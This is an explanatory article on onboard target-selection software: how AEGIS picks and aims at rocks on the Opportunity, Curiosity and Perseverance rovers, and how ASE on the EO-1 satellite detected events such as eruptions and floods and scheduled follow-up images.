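# Onboard software that chooses what a spacecraft observes: AEGIS on the Mars rovers and the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment on Earth Observing-1

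## Why spacecraft choose some targets without waiting for Earth

Scientists on Earth choose most of what a spacecraft observes by studying the latest data, agreeing on targets and sending commands. A few missions have also flown software that chooses some targets on board. It analyses a new image, finds a rock or an event such as a volcanic eruption, and directs an instrument at it before anyone on Earth has seen the image. Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, call this "science autonomy". The term covers choosing what to measure and which measurements to transmit, but not driving or looking after the spacecraft's own systems.

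The two best-documented systems of this kind are AEGIS and ASE. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) finds and ranks rocks for instruments on NASA's Mars rovers. ASE (the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment) analysed images on board the Earth-orbiting satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) and could order a follow-up image. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech manages for NASA, led the work on both. People wrote the criteria for each system, limited it to a handful of actions and looked at the data afterwards. It is less obvious how tightly these limits constrain the software's choices, and the delays that led JPL to build the two systems are a useful place to start.

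### A rover's day

A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. That delay rules out steering a rover in real time, but most of the wait for instructions comes from the communication schedule. Francis, Estlin and colleagues explain in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance* (2024) that operators normally send commands once per Martian day, or sol, early in the sol when Earth is in the sky over the landing site. The rover then works through the whole plan by itself.

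*A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical driving sol of the Curiosity rover, based on the commands for sol 780. The sol begins with the uplink, when the rover receives its commands. The rover first makes science observations at its current position. It then drives, taking some pictures on the way, and photographs its new surroundings when it stops. An orbiter passes overhead and relays data to Earth. The rover still has time for more observations that afternoon and the next morning, with periods of sleep in between, before the next uplink.

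Curiosity gets three to five relay passes in a typical sol, according to *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016), a longer report on the same study. Operators use the term "decisional" pass for the last one whose data reach the team before its next shift begins. Photographs the rover takes after that pass come too late for the next plan.

When an observation needs careful aim, the team can target only rocks it has seen in pictures from the rover's present position, because a drive changes every angle and distance. The rover therefore has to observe the targets in the morning's plan before it drives. When it stops, it often has hours of daylight and power left, but the plan names no targets at the new place. The team can pick some once the new pictures arrive, but it can't send the commands until the next sol at the earliest. In the meantime,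 as Francis and Estlin describe, the rover can take wide panoramas, photograph the sky or run its onboard chemistry laboratory, since none of these needs fine aim.

The wait is often longer. A sol lasts about 40 minutes more than an Earth day, and Curiosity's team mostly works daytime hours on Earth, so the two schedules drift in and out of alignment. When the end-of-day data arrive late in the Earth day, the team doesn't start planning until the next day and misses an uplink. On the sol in between, the team has to limit the rover's activity, especially driving, because a drive would make the pictures it already has useless for aiming. Gaines and colleagues call these "restricted sols" and put them at 41% of Curiosity's sols at the time of their study.

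There is little reason to doubt that count, but the wider diagnosis deserves a bit more caution. The study followed three campaigns totaling 67 sols and left out sampling campaigns. Several of its authors also worked on AEGIS, and they undertook the study to guide their own research on rover productivity. The operations staff interviewed for the study also proposed other solutions, including a shorter planning shift and relay orbiters with more capacity and less delay. A shorter shift would mean fewer restricted sols, but it would not help on the afternoon after a drive, because with one uplink per sol, no target from Earth can arrive before the next morning however fast the team works.

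### Small spots on distant rocks

The lost afternoon limits instruments with a narrow field of view far more than others, according to *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017), the main paper on the software's first year on Curiosity.

ChemCam, an instrument on Curiosity's mast, uses laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy (LIBS) to identify the elements in a rock. A laser turns a tiny spot of the rock into plasma, a glowing gas of charged particles, and the light from the plasma shows which elements are present. The laser reaches rocks up to about 7 metres away. A telescopic camera with a view about one degree across takes pictures of the target before and after the laser fires. SuperCam, ChemCam's successor on the Perseverance rover, adds infrared, Raman and luminescence measurements, which help to identify minerals. It also has a microphone that records the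 laser shots.

Both instruments usually fire at a raster, a preset row or grid of points on one target. Francis and colleagues report that each SuperCam point is 1 to 2 millimetres wide and the whole raster a few centimetres wide, on a rock some 2 to 7 metres away. Francis and Estlin report a spot of less than 1 millimetre for ChemCam. The telescope also has to focus, and SuperCam's autofocus needs a reasonable estimate of the distance to start from. A pointing error of a few degrees makes the laser measure something other than its target, while a panoramic camera with the same error still returns a useful picture.

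Even a target that people have chosen with care can slip past. JPL's project page on AEGIS puts the uncertainty in the mast's pointing at about 2 milliradians, owing to play in the motors, temperature, settling of the rover and the limits of stereo vision. For angles this small, the miss on the rock is the distance multiplied by the angle:

3 m × 0.002 = 6 mm, and 7 m × 0.002 = 14 mm.

The pale veins of calcium sulfate that interest Curiosity's geologists are often less than 5 millimetres wide. AEGIS has a second mode for such small targets that corrects the aim after people have picked the target.

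After a drive, the rover has no preselected target to correct. Before AEGIS, the team could either go without targeted spectroscopy during this time or use blind targeting, which means pointing the instrument in a preset direction and measuring whatever is there. According to JPL, blind measurements frequently miss the materials the team prefers. This matters because geologists want closely spaced measurements along the route so they can follow the chemistry as the terrain changes. The problem is greatest for missions that need to move quickly. Perseverance has long distances to cover, and driving sometimes leaves no time even for observations before the drive.

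During this gap, AEGIS takes a wide-angle picture at the new location, outlines rocks in it, ranks them and aims the laser at the top-ranked one, usually before the team has seen the place. This is now routine. *Mars Curiosity Blog Sols 4852-4858* (2026) reports that in one week of April 2026, ChemCam made three observations aimed with AEGIS and four aimed by people.

### A satellite close to home

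EO-1 was much closer to Earth than the Mars rovers are. It orbited at a height of 705 kilometres, which a radio signal crosses in about two thousandths of a second, but its operators still needed days to react to an event.

Hyperion, the instrument that ASE used, splits light into 220 narrow bands from 0.357 to 2.576 micrometres (from the edge of the ultraviolet well into the infrared). With so many bands, software can tell water from ice or detect the heat of fresh lava. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which keeps the image archive, gives a pixel size of 30 metres and a standard scene of 7.7 by 42 kilometres. Each scene covers only a small part of the planet, so somebody has to decide where to point Hyperion, just as with the laser but on a different scale.

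Before ASE, engineers and scientists chose Earth Observing-1's targets for the coming week at a weekly meeting, which Rabideau, Chien and colleagues (2004) describe in *Mission Operations with Autonomy*. USGS gathered requests from scientists and paying customers. Many places came into view on each orbit, but operating limits allowed only one or two images, and the onboard recorder held about nine scenes. After the meeting, a planner worked out the spacecraft's turns, resolved conflicts by hand and prepared each day's commands the day before. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the team's own 2005 account of the experiment, people picked scenes 7 to 14 days before the satellite flew over them.

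Follow-up was slower still. After EO-1 had sent an image to a ground station, scientists often waited several more days for the data to arrive on tape. In an example from Rabideau and colleagues, scientists who saw a forest fire in an image could ask for a repeat at the next weekly meeting. If the meeting had already happened, they had to negotiate a change with the operations team. If the commands were already on board, the change was usually not worth the risk.

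Radio contact was also brief, though the sources disagree on the number of contacts per day. JPL's validation report gives about five, of ten minutes each, but elsewhere mentions one nominally every three hours, which would make eight. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) also gives eight. With either number, EO-1 was out of touch for more than 22 hours a day.

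The satellite could also image a site again only when its orbit brought it close enough. Its ground track repeated every 16 days. *The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2007) reports three passes in that period that were close enough to overhead for a similar view, while the 2005 paper gives at least five by day and five by night. A flood could rise and drain before people met to consider a request for a second image.

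Much of this delay was organisational, and better organisation on the ground could have removed some of it. Sherwood and colleagues describe a later network in which software on the ground detected events in other satellites' data and sent requests to EO-1. The case for choosing on board was therefore weaker for EO-1 than on Mars. Unlike a ground network, however, ASE could react to EO-1's own image before sending it down. The developers designed ASE for deep-space missions, where commands might go up only every week or two, and EO-1 let them try it close to Earth.

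### The four parts of an onboard choice

"The software chose the target" can mean different things. Dividing such a choice into its candidates, criteria, actions and record makes it easier to see what people control.

The software can choose only from a limited set of candidates. AEGIS picks among the outlines it has traced in one source image, so it cannot choose a rock behind the rover, however interesting. ASE worked from a table of places and overflight times that people had uploaded, and its detectors could read only 12 of Hyperion's 220 bands at a time.

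The software uses the criteria to rank those candidates or to make a yes-or-no decision. AEGIS's criteria include size, brightness, shape and distance, and the team can adjust them with each uplink. Most of ASE's detectors checked pixels against thresholds, and several then compared the number that met them with the number from an earlier image of the same place.

Once AEGIS has selected a rock, it is allowed to point the instrument at it and run a measurement with settings the team has prepared. ASE could do more after a detection. According to Chien and colleagues, it could use the score to decide whether to change an image's priority for transmission, replace the image with a summary, delete it, or have the satellite take another.

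Both systems give people a record to review afterwards. An AEGIS measurement returns the same kind of spectra and close-up pictures as one that people aimed, and the science team discusses both kinds of measurement in its meetings. ASE returned telemetry with the detector's findings and its choice of follow-up. If the software deletes an image, however, nobody can check the detector against it. In the flight tests of cloud detection, the team replaced the deletion with a dummy step so that the spacecraft still sent the image to Earth.

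These parts can fail separately. A sensible ranking doesn't help if the camera was facing bare sand. A poor ranking does little harm if it can only lead to a laser measurement in an otherwise unused hour, but it does more harm if it can lead to the loss of the only image of a flood.

### From 2003 to the present

NASA launched EO-1 in November 2000. Flight tests of ASE began in March 2003, and the software first carried out the full sequence of detecting and responding in January 2004, according to Chien, Sherwood and colleagues in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*. By January 2005 it was running the satellite's observations around the clock. NASA retired EO-1 in March 2017.

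AEGIS made its first choice on Mars on 4 March 2010, the 2,172nd sol of the Opportunity rover. It picked a rock about the size of a football, which the rover's panoramic camera then photographed through 13 filters, according to JPL's *First Image from a Mars Rover Choosing a Target* (2010). Opportunity had no laser, so a poor choice could at worst produce an uninteresting photograph. Engineers installed AEGIS on Curiosity in October 2015, and the science team has used it routinely since May 2016. Tests on Perseverance started in March 2022. The team began using the software that May and gained adjustable settings in February 2023. AEGIS was still selecting targets on both rovers in May 2026.

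Over those two decades the two projects have produced design papers, reports of ground tests, counts from flight, lists of faults, accounts of what scientists did with particular targets, and some experiments with other ways of choosing them. Most of this material comes from the people who built the software. They know the systems best and have published failures as well as successes, but they also wanted missions to adopt their work. JPL's validation report lists as one of the project's two main risks that the results might not be "convincing enough that scientists would use it on future missions", and it includes a plan for lectures, posters and press releases. The dates and image counts in these sources are fairly reliable, but claims that the software picked the right rock need closer checking, starting with who decided which rock was right.

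## Design documents: how AEGIS picks a rock

The developers have described, step by step, how AEGIS runs on each of the three rovers that have carried it. Their papers are good evidence of which settings people control and which commands the software can issue, but weaker evidence of how well it picks targets. Some of the plans in the papers also changed before flight.

### Finding outlines

The source image usually comes from the navigation cameras on the rover's mast. On Opportunity, these cameras had a view 45 degrees wide and took greyscale pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The team sets the camera's direction in the day's commands, usually without a close look at the ground there. The team can also limit the search to rectangles within the picture. *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, by Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, describes this as a way to leave out the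 rover's arm or wheel tracks.

Bornstein, Estlin and colleagues (2011), in *Using a Multicore Processor for Rover Autonomous Science*, give the most detailed account of Rockster, the algorithm that finds the rocks. Rockster first smooths the picture by blending each pixel with the 5-by-5 block around it, so that specks don't register as edges. It then estimates how quickly the brightness changes at each pixel, using the neighbours on either side. If I(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y, the horizontal and vertical rates of change are:

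Gx = [I(x+1, y) − I(x−1, y)] / 2

Gy = [I(x, y+1) − I(x, y−1)] / 2

A large value marks a possible edge. An edge in a photograph is usually a band several pixels wide, so Rockster thins the band to a line by keeping only the pixels where the change is steepest. It starts each line where the change is strong and follows it through weaker stretches.

Rockster still has to turn these lines into outlines of rocks. The horizon produces a long line, and cracks or coarse grain inside a rock produce many short ones. Part of a rock's border can also be missing where the rock is about as bright as the soil behind it. Rockster therefore cuts the lines into gently curving pieces and bridges the gap between any two ends within a preset distance.

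Rockster "floods" the picture to find which pieces enclose an area. Bornstein and colleagues compare this to pouring water in from the sides. The water can't cross a line, so any area with an unbroken border stays dry. Rockster cleans up stray specks and traces the dry areas, and these outlines are the candidates. According to Mobility Engineering's *Memory-Efficient Onboard Rock Segmentation* (2013), this step reduces millions of pixels to hundreds of outlines or fewer.

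For AEGIS, a "rock" is any patch with a closed border. A small crater or a shadowed patch of sand can qualify. Rock layers often don't, because they may have no clear border, as Tara Estlin, who led the AEGIS work, said in a 2016 interview with *Photonics & Imaging Technology*. Flat outcrop sometimes qualifies. It usually differs in brightness from the surrounding soil, but a little debris on top breaks up its edges, and Rockster depends on the gap-filling step to rejoin them.

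The developers normally run Rockster in a cautious mode that rejects doubtful outlines, since a false one can waste a measurement. This mode also misses more real rocks. AEGIS can't select a rock that Rockster hasn't outlined, however well it would have scored, so the cautious setting narrows the choice before AEGIS applies the scientists' preferences.

*Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, by Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, also describes a plan to add a program called TextureCam to Curiosity if space and memory allowed. TextureCam is trained on pictures that people have labelled, and it classifies each pixel by the pattern of light and dark around it. Later descriptions of the flight software mention only Rockster, and in the 2016 interview Estlin still spoke of pattern-based detection as future work. The candidates on Mars therefore come from hand-written rules about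 edges.

### Measuring, filtering and ranking

AEGIS next computes a set of numbers, which the papers call features, for each outline. The simplest is brightness, the average grey value of the pixels inside. Brightness depends partly on the minerals in a rock, but also on shadow and the angle of the Sun. AEGIS uses the spread of grey values as a rough measure of texture.

AEGIS measures a target's size in several ways: the number of pixels, the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the outline, and the two axes of the best-fitting ellipse. On Curiosity, it can also estimate true size, because the navigation cameras take stereo pairs that give the distance. It uses the same pairs to find each target's position and direction from the rover.

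AEGIS measures shape by the elongation of the ellipse and a "ruggedness" score, the perimeter squared, divided by the area. A circle scores 4π, or about 12.6, and a square scores 16. A jagged outline scores higher still because its perimeter is long for its area.

AEGIS then filters the candidates using lower or upper limits that the team can set on any feature. The usual limits remove rocks beyond the laser's range of about 7 metres and outlines so small that they are probably mistakes. On Perseverance, AEGIS also drops targets if the stereo pair gives a poor estimate of their distance.

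AEGIS ranks the remaining candidates with a weighted sum. For Curiosity, Estlin and colleagues write the score f of a target as:

f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

Each x is the value of one feature. Each α is either +1, which favours high values, or −1, which favours low ones. Each β is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the feature matters. AEGIS picks the target with the highest score. To prefer large dark rocks, for example, the team would use +1 for size and −1 for brightness. These choices, the filters and Rockster's settings make up the target profile.

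In their account for general readers, Francis and Estlin describe the ranking a little differently, saying that AEGIS ranks targets by how closely they resemble an optimum that the science team has set. In a weighted sum, if brightness counts in a rock's favour, more brightness always raises its score. Ranking by resemblance could instead put a rock of middling brightness first. The formula is more precise, and under it a team that wants rocks of middling brightness would have to filter out both ends of the range.

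### An invented example

Suppose Rockster has outlined four rocks and the team has chosen a profile for light-toned outcrop. The numbers below are made up. Estlin and colleagues give no rule for putting features on a common scale, so the example assumes that brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and that the size score is the rock's width divided by 40 centimetres.

| Rock | Distance | Width | Brightness | Size score |
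|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pale slab | 3.5 m | 12 cm | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B, greyer block | 5.0 m | 36 cm | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| C, pale ledge | 9.2 m | 40 cm | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| D, pale pebble | 2.5 m | 2 cm | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The filters allow nothing beyond 7 metres and nothing narrower than 5 centimetres. C is too far away and D is too small, which leaves A and B. The profile prefers bright, large rocks, so both values of α are +1. Brightness has a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0.2:

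A: 1 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.86

B: 1 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.73

The laser goes to the pale slab. Now the team raises the weight for size to 0.6 and changes nothing else:

A: 1 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.98

B: 1 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 1.09

The greyer block wins. The winner changes at a weight of about 0.42, where the two rocks tie. The filters matter just as much as the weights. Without them, the ledge would have scored 1.15 and the pebble 0.91 under the first set of weights, and both would have beaten the slab.

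People decide which measurable properties suggest outcrop, because the calculation doesn't test for it directly. In the 2016 interview, Estlin said that scientists name the kinds of rock they want, and the developers then look for properties that should pick those rocks out. Bedrock is often lighter and smoother-edged than loose rock, while rocks thrown out of a crater are usually darker. These rules work only where the local geology fits them, and on some ground the "light-toned outcrop" setting selects pale soil.

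### From the winner to the laser

The team writes the laser commands before anyone knows where the target will be, so the commands tell the rover to measure at a coordinate frame, a reference point that AEGIS later attaches to the rock it selects. Once the frame exists, the rover works out the pointing angles.

On Opportunity and Curiosity, the aim point is the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the outline. This suits odd shapes because the circle's centre is always inside the outline, whereas the average position of a crescent's pixels can lie outside it. For Perseverance, Francis and colleagues place the frame at the target's "centroid", which normally means the average position. This could be a change of method or just looser wording.

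AEGIS also has to centre the whole raster. *Developing Autonomous Science Technology for the MSL Rover Mission* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2015) explains that the team enters the raster's dimensions and the software uses them to calculate the position of the first point. In a three-by-three grid, the first shot has to land one step sideways and one step up or down from the centre.

If every candidate fails the filters, AEGIS places no frame and the rover skips the measurement.

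AEGIS followed these steps on Mars on 14 July 2016, Curiosity's sol 1400. JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* (2016) reports that the rover had just driven about 13 metres and took the source image a few minutes later. The team had set the profile to find bright outcrop and avoid darker rocks, which in that area tended to be loose. AEGIS picked a pale patch, and ChemCam photographed it, fired at a grid of nine points and photographed it again. The target area was about 5.6 centimetres across. ChemCam finished within 30 minutes of the source image.

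The spectra suggested that the patch was bedrock from the Stimson sandstone, a rock unit on the lower slopes of Mount Sharp, the mountain that Curiosity is climbing. AEGIS had chosen the patch by its appearance, so the spectra tested that choice with information the software didn't have. But JPL picked this run to show the public how the system works, so it is weak evidence of how often AEGIS chooses this well.

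### Who decides what

A typical run on Curiosity needs four to eight commands, not counting the laser measurement itself. With these commands, according to Estlin and colleagues, the team sets:

- the direction of the source image
- the filters and the ranking
- the number of top targets to measure
- the layout of the raster and the commands that carry it out.

The team also reserves the power, time and memory in advance. The software picks out candidate areas in the picture and determines which score highest under the team's rules.

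Operators often leave these settings unchanged. Francis and colleagues found that one profile works on many kinds of terrain and can stay in place for long periods. Perseverance's default favours light-toned outcrop. For most runs the team only has to point the source image and verify a few key settings. People set the criteria, but a given choice on Mars may follow a preference that the team settled months earlier for different ground.

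The papers also make clear what AEGIS can't do:

- **Drive.** On Opportunity, AEGIS ran inside the software module that handles driving, because that module could do heavy computation without holding up urgent tasks. Estlin and colleagues state that AEGIS "does not actually drive the rover".
- **Use the arm.** The same paper lists choosing targets for instruments on the arm as future work, and in the 2016 interview Estlin still only hoped for it. JPL's project page now mentions an option on Perseverance to find targets in the arm's workspace with the hazard cameras, but the only instruments it lists AEGIS as aiming are on the mast.
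- **Rewrite its own profile.** The team sets all the feature and filter settings by hand. The papers describe no step in which AEGIS adjusts them in response to what it finds.
- **Claim more time or power.** An early research version included an automatic planner that could find room in the schedule when a good target turned up. The developers left it out on Opportunity because it needed too much computing. Operators can also set a time limit, and AEGIS stops without choosing a target if it runs over.

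These limits are built into the software, which makes them firmer than rules it has to follow. AEGIS has no driving commands, for example, so a bad ranking cannot set off a drive. The limits also belong to particular versions, and the developers have said they want to loosen some of them.

### Correcting an aim that people chose

In its second mode, pointing refinement, AEGIS starts from a target that people have already picked. The source image comes from ChemCam's telescopic camera, the Remote Micro-Imager, and AEGIS can choose only what lies within that image. The camera's round view is 20 milliradians across, which is 6 centimetres at a distance of 3 metres and 14 centimetres at 7 metres.

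The mast's pointing is uncertain by about 2 milliradians, and JPL notes that the points of a laser raster are only 1 to 2 milliradians apart, so an entire row can miss a narrow vein. Before AEGIS, the team had to take a close-up picture, wait for it to reach Earth, work out a correction and send it with the next commands. The team sometimes had to repeat this over several days.

With refinement, the rover takes the close-up as commanded. Rockster outlines small features in it, such as veins or nodules, and AEGIS ranks them by the team's criteria, often for brightness. AEGIS then shifts the aim by a few milliradians to centre the raster on the top-ranked feature. Francis, Estlin and colleagues put the extra time at 90 to 100 seconds in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument*. They also describe a combined mode, in which AEGIS picks a rock in the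 navigation picture and then refines its aim to a small feature on that rock.

Refinement leaves the software some freedom, though much less than picking a rock does. As Estlin explained in the interview, the team can tell the rover to find veins, and AEGIS will find all those it can detect, but it can't identify the one the scientists chose. If two bright veins cross the picture, it may correct the aim towards the wrong one. To fix this on the next rover, Estlin's team planned to have people mark the exact vein in an image and send a compact version of it with the commands.

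### Checks before the laser fires

Bad aim could damage the rover, which is more serious than wasting a measurement on the wrong rock. The laser is strong enough to leave pits in SuperCam's titanium calibration target. The telescope that focuses it can also gather sunlight. Peret, Gasnault and colleagues (2023) warn in *Operations approach for keeping the Mars Science Laboratory ChemCam instrument safe* that at most focus settings the Sun could do severe damage within seconds.

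To avoid pointing at the Sun, AEGIS first keeps to safe parts of the scene. On Curiosity, the team must make sure the source image covers a safe area. The software rejects targets close to the image's edge, because a raster there might stray outside it. The team can also set strict limits on how far left, right, up or down a target may lie. According to JPL's current description, AEGIS also checks targets against the Sun's calculated position at that moment.

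To avoid hitting the rover, AEGIS compares each target with a model of the rover's body that includes the current position of the suspension and arm. It first enlarges the target by the size of the raster, because the outer points could touch a wheel even when the centre is clear of the rover.

Both checks are valid only while the rover and its arm stay still. Driving would change the target's position relative to the rover and the Sun, and moving the arm could block the laser. Perseverance can measure a target some time after choosing it, so AEGIS checks for movement just before the measurement. If the rover or its arm has moved, AEGIS rejects the target and the measurement is lost. The team tries to avoid this by not scheduling such movements between selection and measurement.

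The rover's main flight software provides separate protection. It checks every command that could endanger the instrument, whether people or AEGIS chose the target, and rejects any that would break a safety rule. Peret and colleagues describe Curiosity's rules for the Sun. When ChemCam is focused at about 2 metres, it can tolerate the Sun for a short time, and the mast may track the Sun for up to three minutes. At any other focus setting, the telescope must point at least 13 degrees away from the Sun, and the flight software adds 4 degrees in case the mast gets stuck. The mast also may not point anywhere the Sun will be within the next 24 hours.

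If a hill blocks the Sun, Curiosity's team can also declare that part of the view safe, which suspends the flight software's check there. Engineers changed SuperCam's design so that it can follow the Sun for a whole sol at its safe focus setting.

Perseverance's flight software also blocks the laser from firing if the beam would cross the rover or a margin around it. AEGIS's own checks therefore mainly save time, by removing targets that the flight software would block anyway so that AEGIS can select a safe one. JPL reports that no AEGIS action on Perseverance has ever triggered the rover's protections. This suggests that AEGIS's checks work well, but it also means that AEGIS has never tested the flight software's protection on that rover, so evidence for that protection has to come from elsewhere, including trials on Earth.

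### Three rovers, three versions

AEGIS has kept the same basic method since 2010, but the hardware and the mission changed what each version could do.

| | Opportunity | Curiosity | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Panoramic camera | ChemCam | SuperCam |
| Features in the ranking | One or two | Any number | Several |
| Distance known when ranking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Targets per run | One | Set by the team | One or two at first, later up to five |
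| Fine pointing | None | Refinement from a close-up picture | Correction to about 1 milliradian |
| Memory allowed | 4 MB | 16 MB | 16 MB |

Opportunity had a 20-megahertz processor, and AEGIS had to share it with the software that kept the rover running. The original detection program needed 64 megabytes of memory, and the developers cut that to 4. Bornstein and colleagues report that Rockster alone still often took 10 to 15 minutes. The memory limit also capped how many outlines Rockster could handle at once, so AEGIS might never rank some rocks in a crowded scene.

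The developers couldn't issue a new version of Opportunity's flight software for AEGIS. They loaded it as a separate module before each use and controlled it through an existing command, originally for software that detects dust devils. That command had 33 settings to share among all of AEGIS's needs, which is why the team could rank by only two features. The score was:

f = α₁x₁ + βα₂x₂

With β at 0, only the first feature counted. The borrowed arrangement also meant that the rover reported the positions of up to ten top targets but not their outlines, so people could see where the software had pointed but not exactly what it had taken to be a rock.

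Curiosity's processor runs at 133 megahertz. AEGIS processes a typical picture in under a second on a desktop computer, but Estlin and colleagues measured two to seven minutes in tests on the rover's twin on Earth. JPL now says a full run takes 150 to 450 seconds, and the time increases almost linearly with the number of targets found. Part of that time is spent calculating distances from stereo images, which Opportunity's version did only for the chosen target.

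Perseverance's version arrived in two stages. The first, which the team nicknamed AEGIS-Lite, had standard settings and took measurements only with the laser. On sol 442 it picked two rocks, and a picture in NASA's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap* shows a line of ten laser points on one of them. According to Matthew Brand, an engineer on the SuperCam team, the second version, AEGIS-Heavy, added infrared measurements, could target up to five rocks per run, and could find targets to the rover's right as well as in front.

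The newer version of AEGIS, on Perseverance, can also use a picture that the rover took earlier and keep a chosen target in memory while the rover sleeps. It can put off part of the stereo calculation, which saves about two minutes per run.

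## Design documents: how EO-1 turned a detection into a new image

AEGIS can measure a rock within minutes of finding it. ASE usually had to wait hours or days for EO-1's orbit to bring the same place back into view, and the satellite had other images to take in the meantime. ASE therefore needed a planner as well as detectors. When the detectors found an event in a new image, the planner, CASPER, fitted the follow-up into the schedule, and a program called SCL (Spacecraft Command Language) turned the schedule into commands.

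The design papers give many of the exact rules, including the numerical values used to decide whether EO-1 took another picture, but they mix working features with planned ones. JPL's validation report is a better guide to what the team had set up by 2005, and its claims about follow-up images are noticeably more modest.

### What reached the detectors

Hyperion's data went to the onboard recorder, and ASE then copied a small part of each image into working memory. The cloud detector used six of the 12 bands that ASE could copy, leaving six for whichever other detector the scientists wanted to run.

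The copy covered a patch 256 pixels wide and 1,024 pixels long, according to Chien, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Onboard Science Product Generation on the Earth Observing One Mission and Beyond*. With 30-metre pixels, that comes to:

256 × 30 m = 7.7 km, and 1,024 × 30 m = 30.7 km.

The patch covered the full width of a scene but only part of its length, so the detectors could miss an eruption near one end. The patch used for ice was even shorter, at 15 kilometres according to Castano, Mazzoni and colleagues (2006) in *Onboard Classifiers for Science Event Detection on a Remote Sensing Spacecraft*.

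The data were also rough. On the ground, full processing corrects Hyperion's infrared bands for smearing and echoes. The satellite's processor was too slow for that, so ASE only subtracted a dark calibration image and made simple corrections, which left some infrared values too high. Castano and colleagues therefore developed their ice detectors on images they had processed in the same limited way.

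Chien and colleagues report that the analysis still took about 5 minutes for the heat detector, 5 to 10 for cloud, 30 to 40 for floods and 40 to 50 for snow and ice. In *Realtime Decision Making on EO-1 Using Onboard Science Analysis*, Sherwood, Chien and colleagues list the analysis as the lowest-priority job on its processor because it had no hard deadline.

Each detector first sorted the pixels into classes and then used the number in each class to decide whether the scene contained an event.

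### Heat

JPL wrote the heat detector to find surfaces hotter than about 400 kelvin (127 °C). Hot ground gives off infrared light of its own, and the balance between wavelengths depends on its temperature. Write L for radiance, the brightness at one wavelength, with the wavelength in micrometres after it. In the rules that Chien and colleagues published, a pixel is "hot" if it meets three conditions:

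- L1.65, L2.25 and L2.28 all lie between 0.625 and 750, which excludes dark and noisy pixels.
- The radiance rises steeply enough towards the longer wavelength: (L2.28 − L1.65) / (2.28 − 1.65) > 0.13558. Sunlight reflected from ordinary ground usually falls off in that direction.
- The reading at 2.28 micrometres isn't a lone spike: (L2.28 + L1.65) / 2 < 1.2 × L2.25.

An invented pixel might have L1.65 = 2.0, L2.25 = 3.0 and L2.28 = 3.1. The slope is 1.1 / 0.63, or about 1.75, well above the minimum. The average of the outer two values is 2.55, which is below 1.2 × 3.0 = 3.6, so the pixel is hot. A faulty reading might give 1.0, 1.0 and 4.0. Its slope is steeper, at about 4.8, but its average of 2.5 is above 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2, so the detector rejects it.

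The hottest lava shines so strongly at short wavelengths that the slope can flatten or reverse. The detector has a separate class, "extreme", for these pixels. They don't need to pass the slope test, but they must also be bright at 1.25 micrometres, and L2.28 must be more than half of L1.65.

Reflected sunlight adds to the signal during the day, so the developers wrote one version of the detector for daytime images and another for night. In their 2005 paper, Chien and colleagues say that volcanic activity typically fills only 5 to 30 of the 262,144 pixels in the patch. ASE could respond whenever it found hot pixels, or it could compare their number with the count from an earlier image and respond only to new activity.

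### Cloud and floodwater

The cloud detector came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Griffin, Hsu and colleagues explain in *Examples of EO-1 Hyperion Data Analysis* that it uses six bands, all measuring reflected sunlight, to tell clouds from other bright surfaces. It therefore needs daylight and can't detect clouds in a night image of a volcano. If cloud covered too much of a scene, ASE could discard the image and send CASPER a request for another attempt or a different place.

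Scientists at the University of Arizona wrote the flood detector. Water reflects much less near-infrared light than soil or plants do, so the ratio between two bands can identify it. The scientists developed two versions to cope with different amounts of sediment, which changes how water looks. One divides the brightness at 0.55 micrometres (green) by the brightness at 0.86 (near-infrared), and the other divides the brightness at 0.99 by the brightness at 0.86. Chien and colleagues give the ratios but not the cut-off values.

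The detector counted water and land pixels, then compared the totals with those from an earlier image of the same place. More water meant a flood, and less meant that a flood was receding.

The flood detector depended on the cloud detector to mask out cloudy pixels first. In ground tests, Sherwood and colleagues found that cloud or heavy smoke could make the flood detector fail. This is a serious weakness because the weather that causes floods often brings clouds that hide them.

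### Snow, water, ice and land

The detector for snow, water, ice and land had the hardest job, since it had to separate several bright surfaces from one another and from cloud. One of its measures is a snow index:

index = (R0.56 − R1.65) / (R0.56 + R1.65)

R is the share of sunlight that the surface reflects at each wavelength. Snow is bright in green light but dark at 1.65 micrometres, while many clouds are bright at both. For example, with made-up reflectances of 0.8 in green and 0.1 at 1.65 micrometres, snow scores 0.78, while a cloud with 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.17.

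The index alone isn't enough to classify every pixel. An ice specialist built the first version of the detector by plotting the spectra of 175 sample pixels, choosing ratios and thresholds that separated them, and adding a rule wherever the results looked wrong. The finished version has twenty steps.

Castano and colleagues then used machine learning to train a second version, a linear support vector machine. For each class, it multiplies a pixel's brightness in each of 11 bands by a weight and adds up the results. It then assigns the pixel to the class with the highest total. People still supplied the criteria, but by labelling example images instead of writing thresholds. The team trained the detector on the ground and uploaded it to run alongside the specialist's version.

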